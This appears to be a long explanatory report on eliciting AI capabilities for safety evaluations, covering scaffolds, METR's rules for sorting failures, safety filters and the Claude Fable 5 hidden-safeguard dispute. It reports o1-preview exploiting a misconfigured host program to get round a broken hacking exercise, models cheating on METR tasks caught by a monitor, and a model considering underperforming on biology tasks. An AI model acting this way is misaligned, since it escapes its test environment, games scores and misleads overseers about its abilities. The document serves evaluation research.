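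Both models need to be tested at several levels of effort, because a gain measured between two levels doesn't show whether a model would keep improving with more effort. If the weak model has stopped improving at the highest level tested and the strong one is still improving, the measured gain leaves out more of the strong model's gap. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) quotes an earlier forecast in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. These two scores don't show where the model's improvement ends or whether a stronger model would gain more. Time horizons also need to be measured at several token budgets, since they change with the budget.

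Equalizing effort is hard. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, and in each configuration, scaffolds with higher average scores also used more tokens on average. The better scaffolds may have scored higher partly because they let the model do more work. But success can also increase token use, because an agent that finishes one level continues to the next. The most informative report plots score against tokens for every scaffold and model, and separately lists how many days researchers worked on each model and what access they had.

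McFadyen and colleagues compared models at equal token budgets with a fixed scaffold. Their design can show whether newer models make better use of a larger budget, but not whether they would benefit more from a researcher's work on the scaffold. To test that, assessors would have to spend the same number of researcher days improving each model's scaffold on a development set, then compare the results on a separate test set.

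### Why borrowed tuning biases the comparison

A set-up tuned on one model may not suit the next. AISI describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks". One reason may be that models use the same tools differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) looked at how models edit code inside the same type of general-purpose scaffold. Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the scaffold's own editing command, while GPT-5.5 used that command for 0.5% and made 69.0% of its edits by writing Python scripts. Improving the editing command could therefore help Opus 4.7 a good deal but GPT-5.5 hardly at all.

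Weak and strong models also fail for different reasons. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) roughly doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's score with a scaffold that corrected "mechanical" failures, such as mishandled logins and badly formatted requests to tools. The strongest models fail mainly on complex reasoning. The same scaffold would probably improve their scores only slightly, but this would not show that they had little hidden ability, because the scaffold does not address their reasoning failures.

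The direction of the bias depends on which model the researchers tuned their elicitation method for. If they tuned it for an older model and reused it on a newer one, the newer model will seem to gain little from elicitation and the gap will seem to close. If they tuned it for the newest model and then tested older ones, the gap will seem to widen. Using the same standard scaffold for every model does not by itself remove the bias, because its designers developed it while watching particular models fail.

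Assessors can measure the bias from reusing one set-up by spending equal effort on tuning for each model, then running each model with its own tuning and with the other's. If the strong model does much better with its own tuning than with the weak model's, and the weak model does not show a similar gain from its own, then reusing one set-up understates the strong model's ability more than the weak model's.

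## Fixing failures that hide ability

Tuning a set-up to a model starts with finding out why the model fails. In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating the score a model could reach after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that elicitation first. To make this estimate, the assessor has to read failed runs and judge whether a little more work would have turned them into successes.

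A model's failures are weak evidence about its abilities unless it has a reasonable set-up. METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. The scaffold should let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window (the text it can take in at once). An assessor with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever performs best. If a new model follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than older models did, the set-up isn't finished.

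### Sorting the failures

METR sorts what remains into real limits, trade-offs and the spurious failures that a small, general fix would remove. A real limit has no obvious fix, and nobody knows whether more elicitation would remove it. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the same fix may cause failures on other tasks. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the development set and read the failed runs.
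2. Identify the most important causes of failure and sort them into the three categories.
3. Fix every spurious failure. Try to remove the others with more training or a better scaffold, without fitting the solution too closely to the development tasks.
4. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and the major types of failure have gone. The assessor may also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes, if new types keep appearing in their place.
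5. Run the test set, repair only what the rules allow, and leave the other failures as they are.

| Category | Examples | What the assessor may do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model gives up with plenty of budget left; it waits for approval from a user who does not exist | Fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
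| Real limit | The model misreads a difficult technical idea; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool garbles one particular website | Patch it if the assessor chose to do so during development; otherwise leave it |

Similar-looking failures can belong in different categories. Abandoning a whole task with most of the budget unspent is a spurious failure, because a reminder about the budget would help on any task. Dropping one approach too early is a trade-off, since a model told to persist may waste its budget on a hopeless idea. The garbled website is a real failure, because code written to fix one site wouldn't help with the next. Missing knowledge is a spurious failure if adding the same text to every prompt, such as today's date, would supply it,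 and a real failure if each task would need its own hint.

When a failure comes from a model's habits, METR suggests checking that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and that the mistake recurs, mostly in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the prompt can include a warning about this, but a model that errs in both directions needs better judgement.

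The rules leave the assessor a lot of discretion. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test runs, and the 60 failures are 20 spurious failures, 10 trade-offs and 30 real limits. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 60%. Fixing and rerunning them raises it to 50% if half of the reruns succeed. If the assessor decided beforehand to patch the trade-offs too, and counts both kinds as successes, the score is 70%. METR's summary of the rules forbids correcting real limits at test time, but its list of steps lets an assessor decide in advance to patch one, which could raise the score further. The higher scores suit an assessor who wants an upper bound. To compare two models, the assessor has to make the same choice for both.

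METR worried more about assessors using this freedom to make a model look weak. Its guidelines ask for a written explanation of every failed run, so that a third party can check how the assessor sorted the failures against the transcripts. Excluding or redoing runs should never lower the total score, and a significant drop is evidence of gaming. Failures even on easy tasks may mean the elicitation was poor. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean the assessor overfitted the set-up to the development set.

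When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural groups or that failures in them respond to fixes as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". A failure labelled "real" is therefore one that the assessor could not fix, but another team might be able to.

A broken task can make a model seem less able than it is, or more able. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* describes a hacking exercise in which the server the model was supposed to attack failed to start because of a bug. Most models would have failed, and an assessor reading the transcript would have called the failure spurious. A version of o1-preview instead scanned the network and found a misconfigured control program on the machine hosting the test. It used that program to start a new copy of the broken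 server with a command that printed the answer. The run counted as a success, although the model had not shown the skill the exercise was meant to test.

### How much the repairs recovered

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering. METR got access to an early version on 26 August and to o1-preview itself on 3 September, and tested until 9 September. In METR's basic scaffold, the model struggled to use tools and respond to feedback from its environment, and it scored below existing public models. However, it was better than those models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and correcting others' work.

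METR therefore changed the scaffold to use those strengths. In the new version, o1-preview advised other models, and the scaffold chose among several options at each step. This agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in METR's basic scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR had fixed a mismatch between its tools and a new type of model rather than simply found a better scaffold for all models.

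Even then, METR could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities, because a small amount of work had produced a substantial gain, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and few seemed to reflect fundamental limits. OpenAI's safety advisers, working from the company's own tests, rated the model a low risk for autonomy. They may have been right, but METR's results alone could not have supported that rating, because the agent was still improving when METR's access ended.

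The same thing happened in December 2024 with an early version of o1. METR classed about 70% of the failures it observed as spurious. It defined the term broadly, however, and with earlier models a small amount of work had fixed only about half of the spurious failures. If the same was true of o1, easy fixes would have addressed about 35% of its failures. A model that fails 60 of 100 tasks would then pass up to 21 more, or fewer if fixing one problem only exposes another.

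By November 2025, the repairs were recovering less. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for long programming work, its staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version. Some failures were genuine, and the rest came from tasks that had ambiguous instructions or required tools the model lacked. Removing seven such tasks raised the model's 50% time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The new estimate is well within the original margin of error, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

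Removing the same tasks raised the horizon of GPT-5, the slightly weaker predecessor, by the same 28%, so the faulty tasks had hidden the same proportion of both models' ability. The comparison covers only two similar models from one developer. METR also called the procedure highly biased, because its staff looked for faults only in failed runs. They would have missed faulty tasks that let a model succeed too easily.

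METR also used an automated monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 of the runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, a bigger change than the seven faulty tasks had made. Eight days into the two-week assessment, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and said that METR should ideally repeat its runs.

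In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the horizon as 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The second figure is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure, so it should not be read as an estimate of ability. But no repair to a failed run in METR's earlier reports had changed a result by nearly as much.

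### Refusals and filters

METR counts refusals of dangerous tasks as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning usually removes them. Fine-tuning does not remove filters, also called classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. When a model runs on its developer's servers, an assessor can get past the filters only by finding a jailbreak or asking the developer to turn them off.

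Assessors therefore ask for a version with neither filters nor safety training. In the biology tests of o1-preview, OpenAI had 44 experts compare the model's answers on making biological weapons with answers from other experts. The version without the additional safety training won 72% of the comparisons on accuracy. The safety-trained version consistently refused questions about some stages of the process, so OpenAI published no overall figure for it. If the experts had tested only the safety-trained version and marked its refusals as wrong, they would have badly underestimated what the model knew.

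Tests on an unfiltered version may not reflect the final model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a small number of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model released to the public with extra filters. For expert testing in biology, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version. It expected this version to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare the two directly.

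That assumption can fail. A near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking exercises, while the final version solved 43.0%, about as many as the version without safety training. Safety training therefore doesn't explain most of the near-final version's lower score. An assessor needs an unfiltered copy of the final model, or at least a comparison of the version tested with the final one on tasks that neither refuses.

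Anthropic also noticed that its helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Evaluators need separate checks to determine whether a model is deliberately holding back.

Developers now give some outside assessors this kind of access. Anthropic gave its external testers versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The reasoning is especially useful for sorting failures by cause, because it can show whether a model misunderstood a task or chose not to do it.

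### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Most independent evaluators do not get such access and have to test the public product. This became a public dispute when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a filter triggered in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user.

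Under the original safeguard for requests about building frontier language models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic's launch post omitted this safeguard, which only the system card described. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

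That is a small share of ordinary use, but the safeguard could affect a much larger share of some tests. It covered work such as building the systems that train large models, and assessors test similar skills to find out whether a model could automate AI research. An outside evaluator would have seen a poor answer and could not have told that the model was able to give a better one. Reading the transcript, which is how METR's procedure separates spurious failures from real limits, would not have revealed this.

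Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, described the policy as "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling", but his objection was narrower than the word suggests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised the hidden safeguard but accepted that the visible filters, though frustrating, were consistent with Anthropic's views.

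Anthropic had defended the safeguard as a way to avoid speeding up rival developers who might take fewer precautions. The day after the release, it reversed course and said requests about frontier model development would now visibly go to an Opus model, like other filtered requests. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to reflect the change.

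This ended the hidden weakening of answers, but evaluators still had difficulties. The filters also caught harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though it soon stopped doing so. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, concluded that even professional testers could not easily tell which model they were getting.

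Filter interventions were easier to detect through Anthropic's programming interface than in Claude Code, its coding product. The interface returned a refusal and a stated reason for each blocked request, so evaluators could count refusals separately. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. The filters intervened on about 35% of the long practical tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

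Artificial Analysis left the substitute answers in its scores, which mixed the two models on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI published one set of scores with the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The two sets barely differed on its overall index (75.14% against 74.92%). But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

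Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5's ability, but together they reveal something about it. The difference of 37.62 points consists of questions that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The filters must therefore have blocked at least 37.62% of the questions, leaving Fable 5 at most 62.38% to answer itself. It got 55.56% of the whole set right, so its accuracy on the questions it did answer was at least

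55.56 / 62.38 ≈ 89%.

The model in 94th place thus correctly answered about nine in ten of the questions that the filters didn't block. Its accuracy on the blocked questions is unknown, since they may have been harder or easier than the rest.

Another obstacle was data retention. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

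Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and restored it on 1 July with a new filter. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) cites a debugging test on which the model's score then fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5, and the test scored the other nine as zero. People online concluded that the model had become worse, but most of the fall came from tasks being routed away from it.

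The Batch's article argues that testing without the filters would not settle the matter, because the public cannot use the unfiltered model. That is a good reason for customers to want the filtered score. But the unfiltered score matters more for a finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because the filters would not stop someone who stole the model or successfully jailbroke it. Anthropic ran its main biology tests on versions without the filters, so the dispute does not show that its own assessment understated the model. It does show that outsiders could do little to check that assessment.

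### Whether this work is growing

Errors in formatting and tool use appear to be declining. In 2024, these errors held o1-preview back so much that METR had to redesign its scaffold around them. A year later, the spurious failures METR reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came from the tasks, not from how the model used its tools. As Barnett and Thiergart had tentatively predicted, developers now train models to act as agents, which removes many of these errors before an assessor sees the model. METR also spent that year developing its scaffolds, which may account for part of the improvement.

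After METR's changes, o1-preview only matched the best public model, but it had needed more adaptation than that model because it worked in an unfamiliar way. A future model that departs from current designs could also need extra adaptation, whether or not it is stronger. The risk is greatest when the assessor has only a few days with the model, as METR had with o1-preview.

Filters add more work as models become more dangerous, because developers put the strictest filters on the models they worry about most. A developer can remove nearly all of that work by supplying an unfiltered version, so the effort depends more on the developer's willingness to cooperate than on the model itself.

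Reading the runs is harder. METR's guidelines call for someone to read every test run in which the model fell short of the best score. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and nobody could read hundreds of runs of that length. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one compromise for hacking tasks, in which researchers read a selection of each model's runs across a range of difficulties and used other methods to survey the full set.

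Automated monitors can do some of the reading. METR's monitor for cheating had caught 95% of the known examples in an earlier collection, and with its help staff had to check only 27 of 385 runs. A monitor for spurious failures would be harder to trust because, while cheating usually leaves evidence in the transcript, calling a failure spurious is a prediction that a small fix would work. Confirming that prediction requires making the fix and running the task again.

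## Choosing the scaffold and tools

After fixing the obvious failures, an assessor still has to choose the scaffold, the software through which the model works. The assessor can use a standard scaffold for every model, or spend days or weeks building a better one for the model being tested. The extra work is worthwhile only if the standard scaffold hides a significant part of what the model can do.

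### How the main scaffolds work

ReAct has very few parts. Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests.

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and asks for one action, such as running the failing test.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, in this case an error message, to the record.
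4. The scaffold sends the longer record back, and the model chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

This loop runs each action without checking it first. If the model issues a command to delete a file that it will need later, the scaffold deletes the file. Triframe's rating step checks actions before they run, so a single bad one is less likely to be carried out, but the model has to read and write several times as much for every action. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

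Codex is close to ReAct in that it takes one action after another, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, but it can start subagents, which are copies of the model with smaller jobs, such as searching a large codebase or planning the next steps. A subagent can read hundreds of files and return only the relevant function, which leaves more room in the main agent's context window. Both products give the model much longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

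A scaffold can help a model catch mistakes, save space in its context window and keep track of a long plan. How much it helps depends on whether the model already does these things unaided.

### Evidence that a standard scaffold is enough

In 2024, METR compared its elicitation work on GPT-4 with OpenAI's. It first ran the raw model and two later versions in the same basic agent, which had only a command line and Python. It then kept the latest version, from June 2023, and improved the agent in three stages. The first stage used OpenAI's format for calling tools. The second added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. In the third, the agent generated eight actions at every step, and a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked the best.

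METR tested these agents on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop them, including simple programming, server repairs and research questions. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's three improvements raised it further to 38%, but that gain was not statistically significant. METR concluded that assessors should make sure a model has had basic training in following instructions and acting as an agent. It tentatively thought that a dramatic further increase was hard to achieve after that training.

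The experiment's weaknesses could have biased its results in either direction. METR spent only a day or two adapting its prompt to the raw model, so the 5% figure is probably too low, which exaggerates OpenAI's contribution. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. Its tasks were also not particularly dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to train its models for dangerous tasks. METR developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results cannot show which model had more hidden ability.

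METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, even though METR had fixed how the ReAct version handled long outputs. Scaffolds with the same basic design can therefore give quite different results, so an assessor can't assume that any simple loop is good enough.

In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with those it had measured in its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It used the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the results, recalculating both horizons and counting how often each scaffold produced the longer one. Two equally good scaffolds would each win about half the time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

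METR checked whether its set-up had lowered the products' scores. It read runs in which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, and corrected some scores where the grading program had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Opus 4.5 was still improving in Claude Code near its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Some of the remaining weaknesses came from how people normally use these products. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

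METR's test could have missed a real but moderate gain, because horizons have wide margins of error. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better suited to Codex, though METR doubted that it would double the horizon. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the stronger of METR's own two scaffolds. The result therefore supports running two standard scaffolds and keeping the better score more than it supports running only one.

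Vats and Golev also found small differences in success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three public scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. Goose runs failed mostly through errors in reasoning, OpenHands runs through failing to check the work properly or running out of turns, and OpenCode runs through idle loops that used up the time.

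All three were general-purpose scaffolds, so the study cannot show how much a scaffold built for the tasks would have helped. The difference in token use also matters for assessors with tight budgets. Two scaffolds that reach the same score when tokens are plentiful could score very differently under a token limit if only the one that uses fewer tokens can stay within it.

### Evidence that scaffolds hide ability

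AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two set-ups on SWE-bench over time: the strongest available model in a simple ReAct agent, and the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside AISI. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the outside scaffolds increased the average success rate by "almost 40%". AISI did not specify whether it meant percentage points or a relative increase. If the simple agent solved half the tasks, an increase of almost 40 percentage points would bring the success rate to nearly 90%, while a relative increase of almost 40% would bring it to nearly 70%.

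The two set-ups' scores later converged. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, SWE-bench had become too easy, or outside developers had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models. It also compared one plain agent with the winner of a public contest, in which many teams had tuned their scaffolds to a well-known test. The comparison is therefore a fairly good guide to what the public can get out of a model after its release, but a poor one for estimating what a single assessor could gain in a few weeks.

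The better scaffold is sometimes a simple one. In late 2024, the non-profit Palisade Research reported that a plain agent had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises. Earlier published results were 29% and 72%. Newer models and repeated attempts account for some of the increase, but the rest suggests that the earlier scores understated what models could do and that correcting them did not require elaborate software.

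Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading public scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software repairs. Only 52 repairs succeeded in all five. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o failed 37 repairs that it completed with at least one other scaffold. With each of the remaining four, it failed between 65 and 82 such repairs. An assessor using only one of these scaffolds would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o couldn't do dozens of the repairs. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since one scaffold run five times would not solve exactly the same tasks each time.

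The broadest comparison uses data from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran models both in one generalist scaffold and in scaffolds that earlier researchers had built for particular tests. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models in 2026. The test and the logarithm of the cost together explained about 52% of the variation in scores, measured in log-odds. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In some cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100.

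This does not mean that the scaffold matters more than the model for the highest achievable score. Stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for cost before comparing models removes part of the difference between them. The baseline was also a single, rather unusual scaffold in which the model performs every action by writing Python code. And a scaffold built for one test can fit that test too closely. The Leaderboard had to exclude one because of data leakage.

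Gundlach and colleagues found that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own work consistently raised accuracy and lowered cost. But on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, switching to a specialised scaffold improved some models' results and worsened others'. An assessor who picks the scaffold with the best average across models may therefore underestimate the model being assessed.

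### Whether stronger models depend on the scaffold less

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested whether stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, a prediction it had registered in advance. It ran five models in ReAct, in a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting, and in one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. For Anthropic's models, the prediction held on the easier questions. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. On those questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

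These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the 28-point difference for Opus 4.7 falls to 14. For GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, the difference on the harder questions was 6 points. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two scaffolds had, and it lacked their text editor. Those two had identical tools and helped Opus 4.7 by about the same amount, so the tools may explain much of its gain. The models also ran with their built-in reasoning switched off. With it on, they might have done more of the planning that the scaffolds supplied.

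A second comparison uses Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long tasks that a model carries out through a command line. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists results for many scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6 or the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the scaffolds have results with both models, including one that an AI system wrote for the paper.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
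|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Meta-Harness (written by AI) | 76.4% | 37.6% |

Switching from Claude Code to Terminus-KIRA, the best of the three human-written scaffolds, added 16.7 points for Opus 4.6 and 6.2 for Haiku 4.5. Opus, the stronger model, also gained more in log-odds, 0.76 compared with 0.29. But this is limited evidence, from only two models made by one company, and teams competing for first place on a leaderboard may have tuned their scaffolds mainly for the stronger model.

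Neither comparison is evidence that stronger models can safely be tested with cruder scaffolds. The comparisons also don't establish that stronger models generally depend more on the scaffold, since GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models in the GAIA test and the choice of scaffold affected it very little.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. METR found that ReAct matched Claude Code, but Claude Code had the lowest score of the ten scaffolds in Lee and colleagues' list for Opus 4.6. Claude Code was built mainly for people who check in on the work, so matching it on unsupervised tasks does not show that ReAct is close to the best possible scaffold. The highest scores on the list can exaggerate how much a better scaffold helps, because teams had repeatedly adjusted their scaffolds to the same 89 public tasks.

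Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much tuning a scaffold helps on new tasks. They had an AI system tune a very plain scaffold on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. On those 34 tasks, the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. They suggest that a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the benchmark tasks that current models can solve, and that the models' reasoning limits them on the rest.

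The scaffold greatly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it and is scored on how efficiently it does so compared with people. Wang and colleagues started with a well-made scaffold and let the model rewrite its own notes, tools and instructions as it played. With the same limit on actions, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. GPT-5.6 Terra scored only 4.6 in Codex, its developer's own product, so an assessor who relied on Codex would have concluded that the model could barely play.

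The kind of task matters because a scaffold can either make a model succeed more often at tasks it already solves occasionally or let it solve tasks it couldn't solve before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated these effects by running each task many times. They compared pass@1, the average success rate on one attempt, with pass@k, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts.

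On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from a description of the case, an optimised scaffold raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, by 25 points. With 64 attempts per task, the advantage fell to 3 points. The original scaffold solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once, and the new one solved 49 of those and 7 others. Most of the improvement was in reliability, and someone willing to try the old scaffold 64 times could have got nearly as many correct answers.

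A scaffold can make more difference on questions that require searching for information. One question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used the question itself as its second search and never found the page on the producer, George Litto, so even 128 attempts did not reveal that the model could answer. The optimised scaffold searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

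The gains were smaller on hard questions. On the hard subset of that test, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71% of questions within 128 attempts in the original scaffold and 71% to 73% in the optimised ones. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 78% with no optimisation. In this case, the small model's failures on hard questions came mostly from the model rather than the scaffold, which an assessor who saw only the average improvement would have missed.

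Developers may also adapt a model and its scaffold to each other. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. They suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, though their data cannot show that this happened. If this practice is common, outside assessors will increasingly need the developer's scaffold as well as its model. METR's results show that assessors should not rely on that scaffold alone.

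Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result to measure the most a model can do. This is sensible, but the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If three scaffolds each give a model a 50% chance on each of 50 tasks, the best of the three scores will average about 56%. So the assessor should choose the scaffold on the development set and run it again on the test set. It also helps to include scaffolds that differ in design and tools, because three versions of ReAct would probably miss the same abilities.

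### Whether unused ability is piling up in released models

If scaffolds hide ability, released models may already be able to do much more than anyone has got them to do. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this unused ability is growing.

Some people fear that assessments miss some of a model's abilities, because companies start work on the next model long before they have learned everything the current one can do, and few researchers go back to older ones. In three years people will probably know better ways to use today's models, as happened with GPT-3. If so, a model may pass a danger threshold well before any test shows it, even if assessors can't think of a technique they have missed.

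Those who disagree think the amount of ability that better prompts and scaffolds could bring out has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and brings out much of the ability that once required better prompts and scaffolds. Those who hold this view ask for examples of useful tasks that current models fail at but could do in a better general-purpose scaffold. In their experience, models fail on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because the reasoning is too shallow. They also give little weight to success with a long prompt written for a single task, because whoever wrote the prompt did part of the thinking.

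One way to test the two views is to compare an older model that has the best elicitation with a newer model that doesn't. On SWE-bench, the older model often matched the newer one. AISI found that the newest models in a simple agent had historically scored below the previous generation's best agent. In METR's 2024 experiment, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the most elaborate agent trailed GPT-4 in the same agent by roughly 25 points, which puts it well below the 30% that GPT-4 scored in the basic agent.

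The two sides are closer to agreeing on where unused ability is most likely to be. Developers put far more effort into coding, which earns them money, than into tasks such as running a small business for weeks or operating a computer through its screen. One proposal for bounding the unused ability is to assume that a model could do as well on such tasks as on equally hard ones it was trained for. This gives a cautious estimate, but the assessor first has to decide which coding task is as hard as, say, running a shop for a month.

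The evidence now mostly suggests that a better scaffold would reveal little more of a model's coding ability. The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that in 2026 a strong model could still have a great deal of hidden ability on an unfamiliar kind of task. Dangerous tasks may be more like ARC-AGI-3 than coding, because developers have little reason to train a model to do them well.

Even with better training, present elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced model. They may become less effective gradually before they fail completely, in which case the hidden part of the model's abilities could grow while every known technique revealed less.

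### Letting AI systems do the elicitation

AI systems can now do much of the work of designing scaffolds. Lee and colleagues built a system called Meta-Harness, in which Claude Code running Opus 4.6 reads the code, scores and full transcripts of every scaffold tried so far. It works out why they failed and writes new ones, which the system tests, storing the results for the next round. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and finishes within a few hours.

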